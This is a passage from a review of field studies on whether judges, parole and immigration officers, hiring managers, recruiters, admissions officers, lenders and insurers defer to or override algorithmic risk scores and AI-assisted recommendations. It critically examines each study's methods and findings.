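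Reviews of the wider literature also find small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with modest reductions in incarceration and reoffending. More than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias. In a later review, Lawson and colleagues (2024) found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but they noted a shortage of good studies.

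### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk tools, and that the fading effect in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. They are right that judges do not automatically approve every recommendation, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

Recommendations can influence judges even when judges often override them. The same judges' release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the line where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Some of this drop is reasonable, since a person with a 6 is riskier than a person with a 5. In Kentucky, where Albright could separate the recommendation's effect from that of the risk itself, judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the law advised against it, but they spared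 many more people from it than before.

Some judges have also followed advice that was plainly wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines under which officials use a worksheet to calculate a recommended sentence. Some officials made arithmetic mistakes that set the recommendation too high or too low, and Albright reports that these errors changed the sentences judges imposed. A worksheet is not a risk score, but this study comes closer to a field test of automation bias than any of the bail studies, because anyone could have found the correct answer by checking the sum.

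A recommendation can influence judges without their relying on it too much. Most judges in Angelova's study would have predicted better if they had deferred *more*. However, the bail studies cannot rule out automation bias, because they did not isolate cases in which other evidence contradicted the recommendation. The Virginia result does not settle the matter either, because judges may gradually come to ignore a tool's good advice along with the bad.

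All of these studies come from the United States, where many judges face election and money bail is common. Kentucky's tool was a checklist, and the PSA and the mid-Atlantic tool also add up points. The mid-Atlantic scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more advanced machine-learning model. With a points system, a judge can see why someone with two missed hearings and a pending charge gets a 6. No trial has yet tested whether judges would dismiss a score more readily, or find it harder to argue with, if it came from a more complex system that gave no such reasons.

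## Records of parole, supervision and detention officers

Police, prison and immigration officials often have a long queue of files and a superior who can reverse their decisions, whereas a judge who rejects a risk score answers to no manager. One might therefore expect these officials to follow scores more closely than judges do. Records from Spain fit that expectation, but records from American agencies fit it only in part.

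### Two Spanish tools with 95 percent agreement

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers into a program called VioGén. The program produces a score from "no risk" to "extreme risk", as The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) explains. The officer then chooses from the protective measures linked to that score. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, these range from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button.

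Officers can raise a score if they see a greater danger. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that the score stays unchanged 95 percent of the time and concludes that officers are handing their agency to the system. The figure comes from a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the 2014 result. Eticas also restates the figure as 95 percent of officers leaving the score alone, which is a different claim because the changes could be spread across all officers or made by only a few.

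High agreement between officers and an algorithm's scores does not by itself prove deference, especially in VioGén. The officer fills in the questionnaire, so the score may already reflect the officer's own view of the danger. And if officers can only raise scores, those who think a score is too high cannot record their disagreement.

Low VioGén scores can be dangerously wrong. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, 8 percent of women with a "negligible" score and 14 percent with a "low" score reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. These figures do not establish that the police ignored evidence of danger in those 55 cases. If most women receive low scores, many of the deaths will occur among them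 even when the tool ranks risk fairly well. The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025.

Catalonia's prisons use the RisCanvi tool for decisions about parole, temporary leave and transfers. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and rate a list of risk factors, and the program uses the ratings to classify the prisoner's risk as low, medium or high. About 100 validators then accept or change the result. In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan justice official said that the validators' decision matches the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". This figure is the official's estimate and isn't based on an audit.

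Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* reports that Catalan government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75 to 80 percent. At that rate, 20 to 25 of every 100 ratings would be wrong, and validators who change five could correct at most a quarter of those errors. They may be unable to correct more, because many errors are impossible to spot in advance. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If so, validators who defer to it may be accepting lower risk ratings than they would have chosen, which would favour the prisoners.

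### Parole supervision in Georgia

Parole officers in the American state of Georgia, who decide how closely to supervise people after release from prison, depart from their tool far more often. The tool recommends standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision, the strictest level, for 9 or 10. In a working paper, *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 16,140 cases of people released between 2013 and 2015 and found that officers overrode the recommendation about 24 percent of the time. Powell works for the agency that employs the officers.

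The main analysis covers the 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers followed the tool in 6,157 of these cases. The paper's summary table counts 1,254 overrides towards stricter supervision and 941 towards more lenient supervision, but the totals from a second table are the other way round, and the summary table's own averages fit those totals. The authors probably swapped the two counts. The arrest rates agree in both tables, so the mistake does not seem to affect the results.

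The table shows how many people in each group had a new arrest within three years.

| Recommended supervision | Officer followed the tool | Officer chose stricter | Officer chose more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides lowered the arrest rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Lenient overrides made no significant difference. They conclude that officers are good at picking out people who benefit from closer supervision.

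The first result would look the same if officers had no such skill. Suppose that 63 of every 100 people on high supervision would be arrested, and that specialised supervision prevents 7 of those arrests whoever receives it. An officer who moved people up at random would then see an arrest rate of 56 percent, the figure in the table. To show that officers predict better than the tool, a researcher would need to know that the people officers moved up would have been arrested more often than others with the same score *if their supervision had stayed the same*. Researchers can still observe arrests under closer supervision, which they cannot do when a judge detains someone, but the supervision may change how many arrests occur.

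The people whom officers moved up may also have been less likely to be arrested anyway. On average, they had fewer past felony arrests than those whose officers followed the tool (5.1 against 5.6) and fewer drug arrests (1.3 against 1.9), but they had more convictions for violence and had spent longer in prison. Officers seem to have responded to how serious a person's crimes were, which differs from how likely a new arrest was. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimated effect of stricter overrides from 8.0 to 6.0 points, so part of the difference probably came from which people the officers chose to move up.

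Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were assigned to officers at random. This would let them compare parolees assigned to strict and lenient officers, as researchers do in studies of bail judges. But in their main equation they compare parolees who received different decisions, and those decisions were not random.

The lenient overrides are better evidence of good judgement. The people who received them had more past felony arrests (6.2) and more earlier parole revocations than those whose officers followed the tool, yet they did no worse under looser supervision. The officers may have known something that was not in the record, or the extra supervision might have achieved little for anyone with those scores. Either way, the overrides saved staff time without a detectable rise in arrests.

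### Parole boards in Pennsylvania and New York

Pennsylvania's parole board has used a machine-learning tool, the random forest mentioned earlier, since 2012. Berk (2016) studied its introduction in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*. Each forecast predicted no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent one, and came with a reliability rating. During the second half of 2012, some forecasts were ready before the prisoner's hearing and others came too late. The timing was mostly a matter of chance, so Berk could compare the two groups almost as in an experiment. The main exception was that staff gave priority to prisoners convicted of violence.

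Among 14,283 prisoners at their first hearing, the board paroled 62 percent without forecasts and 58 percent with them, a difference that Berk considers too small to matter. The next table shows the share paroled when the forecast had a high reliability rating, with separate figures for prisoners whom the board's own system flagged as violent because of their current conviction.

| Forecast | Not flagged, board had no forecast | Not flagged, board saw forecast | Flagged, board had no forecast | Flagged, board saw forecast |
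|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to parole people whom the tool rated as safe. Its files already contained much of the same information, so most of its later agreement with the tool was not deference. The one large change was a drop in parole for prisoners with no violence flag but a forecast of violent arrest. One would expect a forecast to matter most for these prisoners, because it contradicted the board's own label. But the number of prisoners in each group is not published, so the drop could be due to chance.

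Berk also argues that the forecasts changed which prisoners went free. He built a model to imitate the board's decisions when it had forecasts, then applied it to cases that the board had decided without them. The model would have reversed 17 percent of the paroles and 48 percent of the refusals, or about 29 percent of all the decisions. But the model was wrong about the board's decisions roughly 30 percent of the time, so the reversals may just be its own errors. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

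After the forecasts were introduced, the odds of a nonviolent arrest during parole fell by 19 percent and the odds of a violent arrest by 34 percent. Based on the odds Berk gives for the period just before the change, the share of parolees arrested fell from about 31 to 27 percent for nonviolent offences and from about 3.3 to 2.3 percent for violent ones. The forecasts cannot easily explain this if they barely altered the board's decisions. Officials also made a substantial effort to teach board members about risk at the time, and Berk suggests that this may have led them to examine files more closely. Any other change around the start of 2013 could have contributed too.

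Boards can also refuse parole to people who pose little risk. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* uses machine learning to predict arrests among people released in New York from 2012 to 2015, and concludes that the state's board could safely release many of the people it keeps in prison. The researchers made these predictions themselves, so the study is evidence about the board's judgement, not about whether it defers to algorithmic scores.

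### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. The officer agrees with the tool's recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to the supervisor without a recommendation. ICE then removed the release option and made referrals much rarer. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

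Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made shortly before and after the new software took effect. The people ICE arrested were unlikely to have changed overnight, so a sudden change in decisions can be attributed to the software. Releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

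Hausman cannot separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from that of ICE's simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores. Still, officers did not compensate for the change by releasing people on their own initiative. ICE had in effect introduced a stricter detention policy by editing software, without having to announce it.

These officers did not generally defer to the tool. Before the change, they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. They were also partly responsible for the change. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) used records from the New York City area that civil-liberties lawyers had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Supervisors' override rate for people with a low risk to public safety rose from about 15 percent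 in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. It dropped quickly once the tool stopped recommending release.

ICE judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, so its designers had a reason to make the advice match what staff already wanted. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) found the same process in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. In an early version, officers disagreed with about 33 percent of low ratings for security risk and 18 percent of high ones. In the version in use before the 2016 election, they disagreed with about 20 percent of low ratings and 2 percent of high ones. Koulish and Calvo add in the published version of the study that larger gaps of this kind led to more punitive scoring in later versions. An agency that treats a low override rate as a sign of quality can therefore achieve one by copying its officers'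 habits, including any bias, into the tool.

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the tool's scoring method for the first time and argues that the method followed enforcement policy more than risk. From 2015, for example, the flight-risk score depended mainly on when a person had entered the country, whereas earlier versions gave weight to family and a stable address.

### Caseload, hierarchy, blame and rank

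Georgia's parole officers overrode a larger share of recommendations than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, so officials do not always defer more than judges. The ICE officers stand out because they almost never overrode advice to detain, which those judges often rejected. Hausman knows of no court where judges almost never override such advice.

A heavy caseload is one possible reason, since writing down a disagreement takes time. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish police question VioGén less when they have more work. Koulish and Calvo tested the effect of caseload at ICE and got contradictory results. Officers' tendency to dispute low ratings more than high ones was weaker in busier offices with the early version of the tool, but stronger in them with the later version.

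Hausman suggests hierarchy as the explanation, though he did not test it. ICE officers answer to supervisors, and supervisors did overrule more releases after June 2017. The surge of overrides in New York also began in the month when the head of the department that oversees ICE told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. But obedience cannot fully explain the officers' behavior, because the Obama administration had introduced the tool partly to restrain detention, and officers resisted it for years. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' disagreement rose from about 4 to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump that September. Officers disputed 26 percent of low ratings for security risk over the six weeks surrounding the endorsement, but 43.5 percent on the first day after it and 53.1 percent on the second. Two days of data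 are limited evidence, but they suggest that officers were expressing their own views.

Fear of blame would explain why officers override towards detention, since a mistaken release is easier to see than a mistaken detention. In line with this, Koulish and Calvo found more disagreement about security risk than about flight risk. But officers who simply favour detention would behave the same way. No study of officers has separated the two motives, as Albright tried to do for Kentucky's judges.

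None of these studies tested the effect of rank. Judges and officers differ in status, legal independence, the cases they see and the tools they use, so comparing their override rates cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. A direct test would give officers of the same grade the same files and scores, and vary only whether a supervisor could reverse their decisions.

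## Company studies of hiring and lending

Employers and lenders can measure results that courts cannot. A company knows how long each new employee stays and which borrowers fall behind, and it can assign applicants at random to different procedures. But it never learns how the people it turned away would have done, a problem that research on bail shares. Companies also choose which researchers may use their data, and several of the researchers cited below had ties to the firm they studied.

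### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that recruited for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Of the employees who left, half were gone within about 99 days, although the companies typically paid for several weeks of training. The companies therefore bought an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how well people with similar answers had done in the job. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

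The test contained useful information. After a location adopted it, its new employees stayed about 25 percent longer, allowing for changes at other locations over the same period.

Hoffman and colleagues then examined 445 managers, who hired 91,000 people with the test available. To measure how often each manager overrode it, they calculated an *exception rate* for every group of applicants:

exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / highest value possible for that group

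Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over four greens for one yellow, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is ten, which would come from hiring two yellows, so the exception rate is 40 percent. The average rate in the study was 22 percent.

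Managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires. When a manager's override rate was one standard deviation above average, the people they hired stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with those hired by colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers overrode the test only when they had good private information, the people they hired against its advice should have stayed at least as long as those they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many overrides came from bias or mistakes.

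The exceptions were not assigned at random, and the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would therefore appear to have overridden the test. Such cases are less likely where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held there too.

A more direct check used applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed 14 percent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12 percent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows chosen ahead of them was only 4 percent and could easily be due to chance. These applicants may have been the best of those passed over, since the managers did eventually hire them. The evidence is therefore fairly strong against choosing reds over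 greens or yellows, but weak against choosing a yellow over a green.

Tenure is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, because it does not distinguish employees who fail at the job from those who leave for a better one. Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output for about a quarter of all hires, and found no clear relationship between it and exceptions. Overriding the test seems to have reduced retention somewhat without making new employees noticeably more or less productive.

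These managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback or limiting the discretion of those who make many exceptions. They also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs or jobs that depend on teamwork.

### Candidate search at a Danish job portal

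Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates and contact about 23 for each vacancy. Since 2023 an algorithm has offered them an optional list of 100 candidates before they start searching. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the results for 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

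Their measure is the share of women in the database who were contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the algorithm's list, with no recruiter involved | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched manually | 0.813 |
| Recruiter used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
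| – contacts taken from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found in the later search | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produced the fairest result, but the reported difference between this combined method and manual search is doubtful. The paper's text gives it as 0.063, while the ratios in the table differ by only 0.041. The larger figure matches the difference between manual search and the search that followed the list, so they may have copied it by mistake. It is unclear whether the smaller difference is statistically significant.

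Recruiters also decided when to use the list, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy looked. The top of the algorithm's list had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where they used it and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. The two groups of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose anyone, which could account for most of the 0.041.

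The comparison between recruiters and the algorithm is more reliable because it can be made within the same vacancies. Where recruiters used the list, they raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.854. Wilson's participants largely copied a biased tool's choices, but they chose from only five CVs, whereas the Danish recruiters could search the whole database themselves.

It is less obvious why the recruiters chose more women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have wanted a diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. The algorithm's preference for men may date from when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the algorithm kept reproducing the choices they made then, even after Jobindex began hiding those details.

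A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination, since it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified. If Jobindex had more vacancies for builders than for nurses, the ratio would fall even if every recruiter were impartial. But women were less likely to be contacted within 74 of 87 job categories, including childcare (0.73), where most of the CVs were from women. They were more likely to be contacted for executive management (1.39). These figures still do not compare equally qualified people, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

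### Interviews conducted or scored by AI

Some employers now let software conduct the interview but leave the decision to a recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters reviewed every interview and the results of a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

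Job offers went to 8.70 percent of applicants interviewed by a recruiter and 9.73 percent of those interviewed by the AI, an increase of 12 percent, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. The share of all applicants who started work and stayed at least a month was 17 percent higher with the AI. Among those who accepted an offer, people interviewed by the AI were about 6 percent more likely to be in the job a month later, so the extra offers do not seem to have gone to weaker applicants. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

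Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to better information. The AI covered more of the required topics, and its interviews contained more of the features that predicted an offer in recruiter-led interviews. But recruiters also judged the AI's interviews differently. They gave them higher marks, mainly by giving medium marks in place of low ones, and relied less on those marks and more on the language test when deciding. In the other group, recruiters marked interviews they had conducted themselves. They may have been harsher on people they had spoken to, or less sure what to make of a conversation they had only reviewed.

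The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a later model by Jabarian and Reshidi based on the same experiment. In the model, letting applicants choose leaves weaker ones worse off than random assignment would if employers treat the choice as a sign of ability.

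Many employers use a cheaper format, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. A live interview reduced the share who continued applying by 17 percentage points, and a recorded one by 45 points, or about half. Recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more candidates to be competing when they were used.

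Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then assessed the same 1,019 interviews. Compared with the recruiters' shortlists, those based on the AI's scores had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher and a share of people from under-represented racial minorities over 7 points higher. An employer that adopted the whole package would lose more women at the interview stage but favour those who remained. Which effect is larger would depend on the job and on how many people the employer shortlists.

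Avery and colleagues also looked up applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' marks varied with the time of day, and their impression of the first answer influenced their marks for the rest. This noise may explain part of the AI's advantage. But career success depends partly on what other employers reward, and most of the hundred largest American companies use this tool. Some applicants may have found jobs because other employers' software gave the same answers high scores.

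*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job. The researchers sent some through an AI interview, and recruiters read its report before choosing whom to advance. For the others, recruiters chose with the help of a conventional CV score. Each route sent 35 people to a final interview with a human interviewer who did not know how they had been selected. Of those from the AI route, 54 percent passed, compared with 34 percent from the other.

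The gap of 20 percentage points amounts to 19 people against 12. Its standard error is 12 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to more than 40 points. The experiment compares the information from an interview with the information from a CV. It does not compare a machine with unaided human judgement, because an algorithm had scored the CVs in the conventional route. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the interviewing software.

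Only 24 percent of those invited to the AI interview completed it. Aka and colleagues found little sign that the best applicants were more likely to drop out, whereas Avery and colleagues found that recorded interviews did deter the best applicants. Unlike the recorded interviews, micro1's software holds a conversation. In both experiments, however, most people asked to interview without a live interviewer never had their answers judged.

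### Two scores for the same applicant

A score also depends on choices unrelated to the person being scored, such as which years of past data the developers used. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether the resulting differences in scores affect expert reviewers' decisions. They worked with a selective American university that shows its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission.

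The researchers built two models in the same way, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. An officer who deferred to the score would have admitted more applicants when shown the higher of the two scores.

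| Score shown, where the two models disagreed | Admitted |
|---|---|
| Higher | 4.4% |
| Lower | 4.0% |

The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it may be due to chance. Larger disagreements between the models did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw, and that effects above about one percentage point are unlikely. But only about 4 percent of applicants get in, so an extra percentage point would improve a person's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy deference, but not an effect that would matter to an individual applicant.

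The officers had plenty of other material, including essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files to read early. In Kentucky, where the state told judges what to do with a score, decisions changed much more. The experiment cannot show whether the officers ignored the scores or took them seriously but discounted small differences. It also did not measure whether either model was fair.

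Lee and colleagues also cite De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), who studied child-welfare hotline workers whose software sometimes displayed an incorrect estimate of risk. The workers followed the tool less often when its estimate was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. This study comes closer to testing automation bias than most of the court studies do, and the workers avoided that bias at least in part.

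### When a filter acts first

The admissions officers could compensate for arbitrary differences because every application still went to a person. The managers in Hoffman's study could also hire an applicant rated red. But many employers use scores earlier, to decide which applications a recruiter opens, so recruiters never see some of the rejected candidates and cannot override those rejections.

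Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them would do it very well. A filter passes 200 applications to the recruiter, including 60 of the best 100. The filter has already rejected the other 40, so they stay out however carefully the recruiter reads. If the company checks how often the recruiter departs from the ranking of the 200, it may find a great deal of independent judgement, but the recruiter can't use that judgement to help the 40 good applicants who were filtered out.

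Filtering shifts judgement from recruiters to the managers or software developers who decide what counts as a good employee and where to set the cut-off, usually before anyone has applied. Some applicants also decide to drop out during an automated interview. Recruiters compare only the people who are left. In a legal dispute, the company can truthfully say that a person made the final choice, although the outcome for most applicants did not depend on that person.

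With a cut-off, the harmless disagreements between the two models in Lee's study would also have affected who was rejected. If the university had sent its officers only applications scored 9 or 10, an application with a 9 from one model and an 8 from the other would have been read or rejected depending on which years of data the developers had used. Such differences were common, since the two scores were 1.5 points apart on average.

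A filter limits whom a recruiter can choose, but the recruiter can still discriminate among the candidates it lets through. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019) in which people chose from lists balanced by gender. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences.

Employers can preserve a role for recruiters' judgement by letting them bypass the filter. At Jobindex, recruiters can search the whole database after looking at the algorithm's list, or instead of using it. A company could also send its recruiters a small random sample of rejected applications without saying which ones they are. This would show whether the filter rejects people recruiters would have wanted, and hiring some of them would show how they perform. Without such a check, the company has outcomes only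 for people its filter selected, and a new version trained on those outcomes may repeat the same mistakes.

The same problem arises when a lender's software refuses an application before any employee reads it. This is one reason why the court in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit score, considered how heavily lenders rely on a score as well as who formally refuses the loan.

### When lenders adjust or replace the model

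Loan officers have long argued that they have information about borrowers that a formula leaves out. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this claim with 428 companies that sell goods on credit to other businesses. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to predict late payment and recommends a credit limit for each customer. A random half received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information".

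Among lenders with the slider, the gap between the credit they gave and the credit the model recommended grew 18 percent more than among lenders without it. The lenders with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their increases were larger on average than their cuts. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

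Lenders with the slider reduced credit risk only for private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence. They did no better with public companies or with private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues infer that the model could already use the public information about those firms, so lenders' own knowledge helped only where little was public.

Lenders with the slider did worse on credit risk where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, but their future sales orders also grew more. The model was designed only to assess credit risk, while the lenders had other aims too, including sales. A supplier may reasonably accept some late payments to win business, and a measure based on repayment alone would count that as poor judgement.

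Lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommended limit, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It was fairly short, and lending between businesses differs from consumer credit. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

The results were less favourable to people in car loans. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports an experiment in which one of the ten largest car lenders randomly assigned applications to human or automated underwriting. The automated process earned 10.2 percent more profit on its loans and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. If 100 in every 1,000 loans approved by people had defaulted, about 93 in every 1,000 approved by the automated process would have. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the human underwriters' performance fell sharply while the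 software's hardly changed.

This seems to contradict the common advice to automate easy cases and leave difficult ones to staff, as well as Costello's finding that people help most when a borrower is hard to assess. But a complex application does not necessarily give the underwriter more private information. A supplier may have dealt with a small customer for years, whereas a car lender's underwriter usually knows an applicant only from the file. A complex application then leaves the underwriter with a harder version of the software's calculation.

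Jansen and colleagues also found a larger gap at the thresholds where employees' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. An employee who earns a bonus for every approved loan, for instance, has a reason to approve someone just below the threshold. Employees can influence even a fully automated decision if they enter the data. Slides on *Rise of the Machines* cite Berg and colleagues (2013), who found that loan officers have an incentive to manipulate the recorded facts to get applications approved. The officer's judgement then still affects the decision, but a count of overrides would not include it.

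In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions drew on *soft information*, meaning knowledge that is hard to record as numbers, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. A lender deciding where to keep people involved should therefore consider what its staff know and how it pays them, as well as how difficult the case is.

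A score can also affect how hard people work. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar report a randomised trial with a bank whose committees decide on small-business loans. Committees that received a credit score got through more work and passed fewer decisions up to managers. They also worked harder when they only expected to see the score later, so new information from the score cannot be the only reason for the effect. One explanation is that members knew someone could now compare their decision with a standard. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did the opposite, making less effort when they had a good tool.

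Loan officers also made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically in a field experiment by Tian Lu, published as *The Power of Disagreement* and described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In the laboratory, similar encouragement often made people reject good advice along with bad. Loan officers may do better because they have experience and can draw on facts outside the file, as Chen's results would suggest. The gain would probably be smaller for officers who know nothing beyond what the model uses.

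### Discretion and race in mortgage lending

A lender can predict default well and still treat one group worse, so whether discretion leads to discrimination is a separate question. The slides on *Rise of the Machines* cite research by three teams, led by Fuster, Bartlett and D'Acunto, as evidence that automated lending can reduce discrimination. A formula that does not use race at least applies the same weights to everyone, whereas a loan officer can be more patient with some applicants than with others.

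American mortgage lenders usually run an application through an automated underwriting system and then make their own decision, so the two can be compared directly. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the automated results to see how lenders treated white and minority applicants with similar finances. Minority applicants were considerably more likely to be refused, but recorded risk factors such as credit scores and debt explained most of the gap, leaving about 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers attribute at least part of this remaining gap to risk factors that lenders could see but the study's data did not include.

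This is evidence that lenders' discretion now accounts for a small part of the difference in refusals. But even a one-point gap could mean thousands of refusals in a market with millions of applications. The comparison also covers only people who applied, so it misses anyone a loan officer discouraged from applying.

It also takes the risk factors as given. The automated systems do not use race, but they approved minority applicants less often because those applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average. If these differences reflect earlier discrimination in jobs, housing or credit, a lender that follows the system exactly will pass them on. Default records cannot reveal this because they show who failed to repay, but not why they were short of money. They also do not show which borrowers kept up their payments only by going without things they needed.

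## Investigations and lawsuits on insurance pricing and claims

The two main decisions insurers make about a customer are what to charge and whether to pay their claims. In pricing, people use their judgement to set the formula, but hardly ever to set an individual customer's price. In health insurance, a clinician is often supposed to decide claims under the law or the insurer's own documents, and patients have sued two large American insurers, alleging that this did not happen.

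### How a premium is computed

If a car insurer's customers make 5 claims per 100 cars each year, at an average cost of $8,000, the expected cost is $400 per car. If a third of the premium covers expenses and profit, the starting price is $600. Actuaries use past claims to estimate how much each recorded fact raises or lowers the expected cost, and turn each estimate into a multiplier. The table shows prices for two drivers, based on invented figures.

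| Step | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $600 | $600 |
| Area | × 1.20 | × 1.20 |
| Age | × 1.10 | × 1.10 |
| One past accident | × 1.30 | × 1.30 |
| Credit-based insurance score | × 0.85 | × 1.40 |
| Low mileage | × 0.95 | × 0.95 |
| Annual premium | $831 | $1,369 |

The drivers differ only in their credit-based score, which costs the second one an extra $538 a year.

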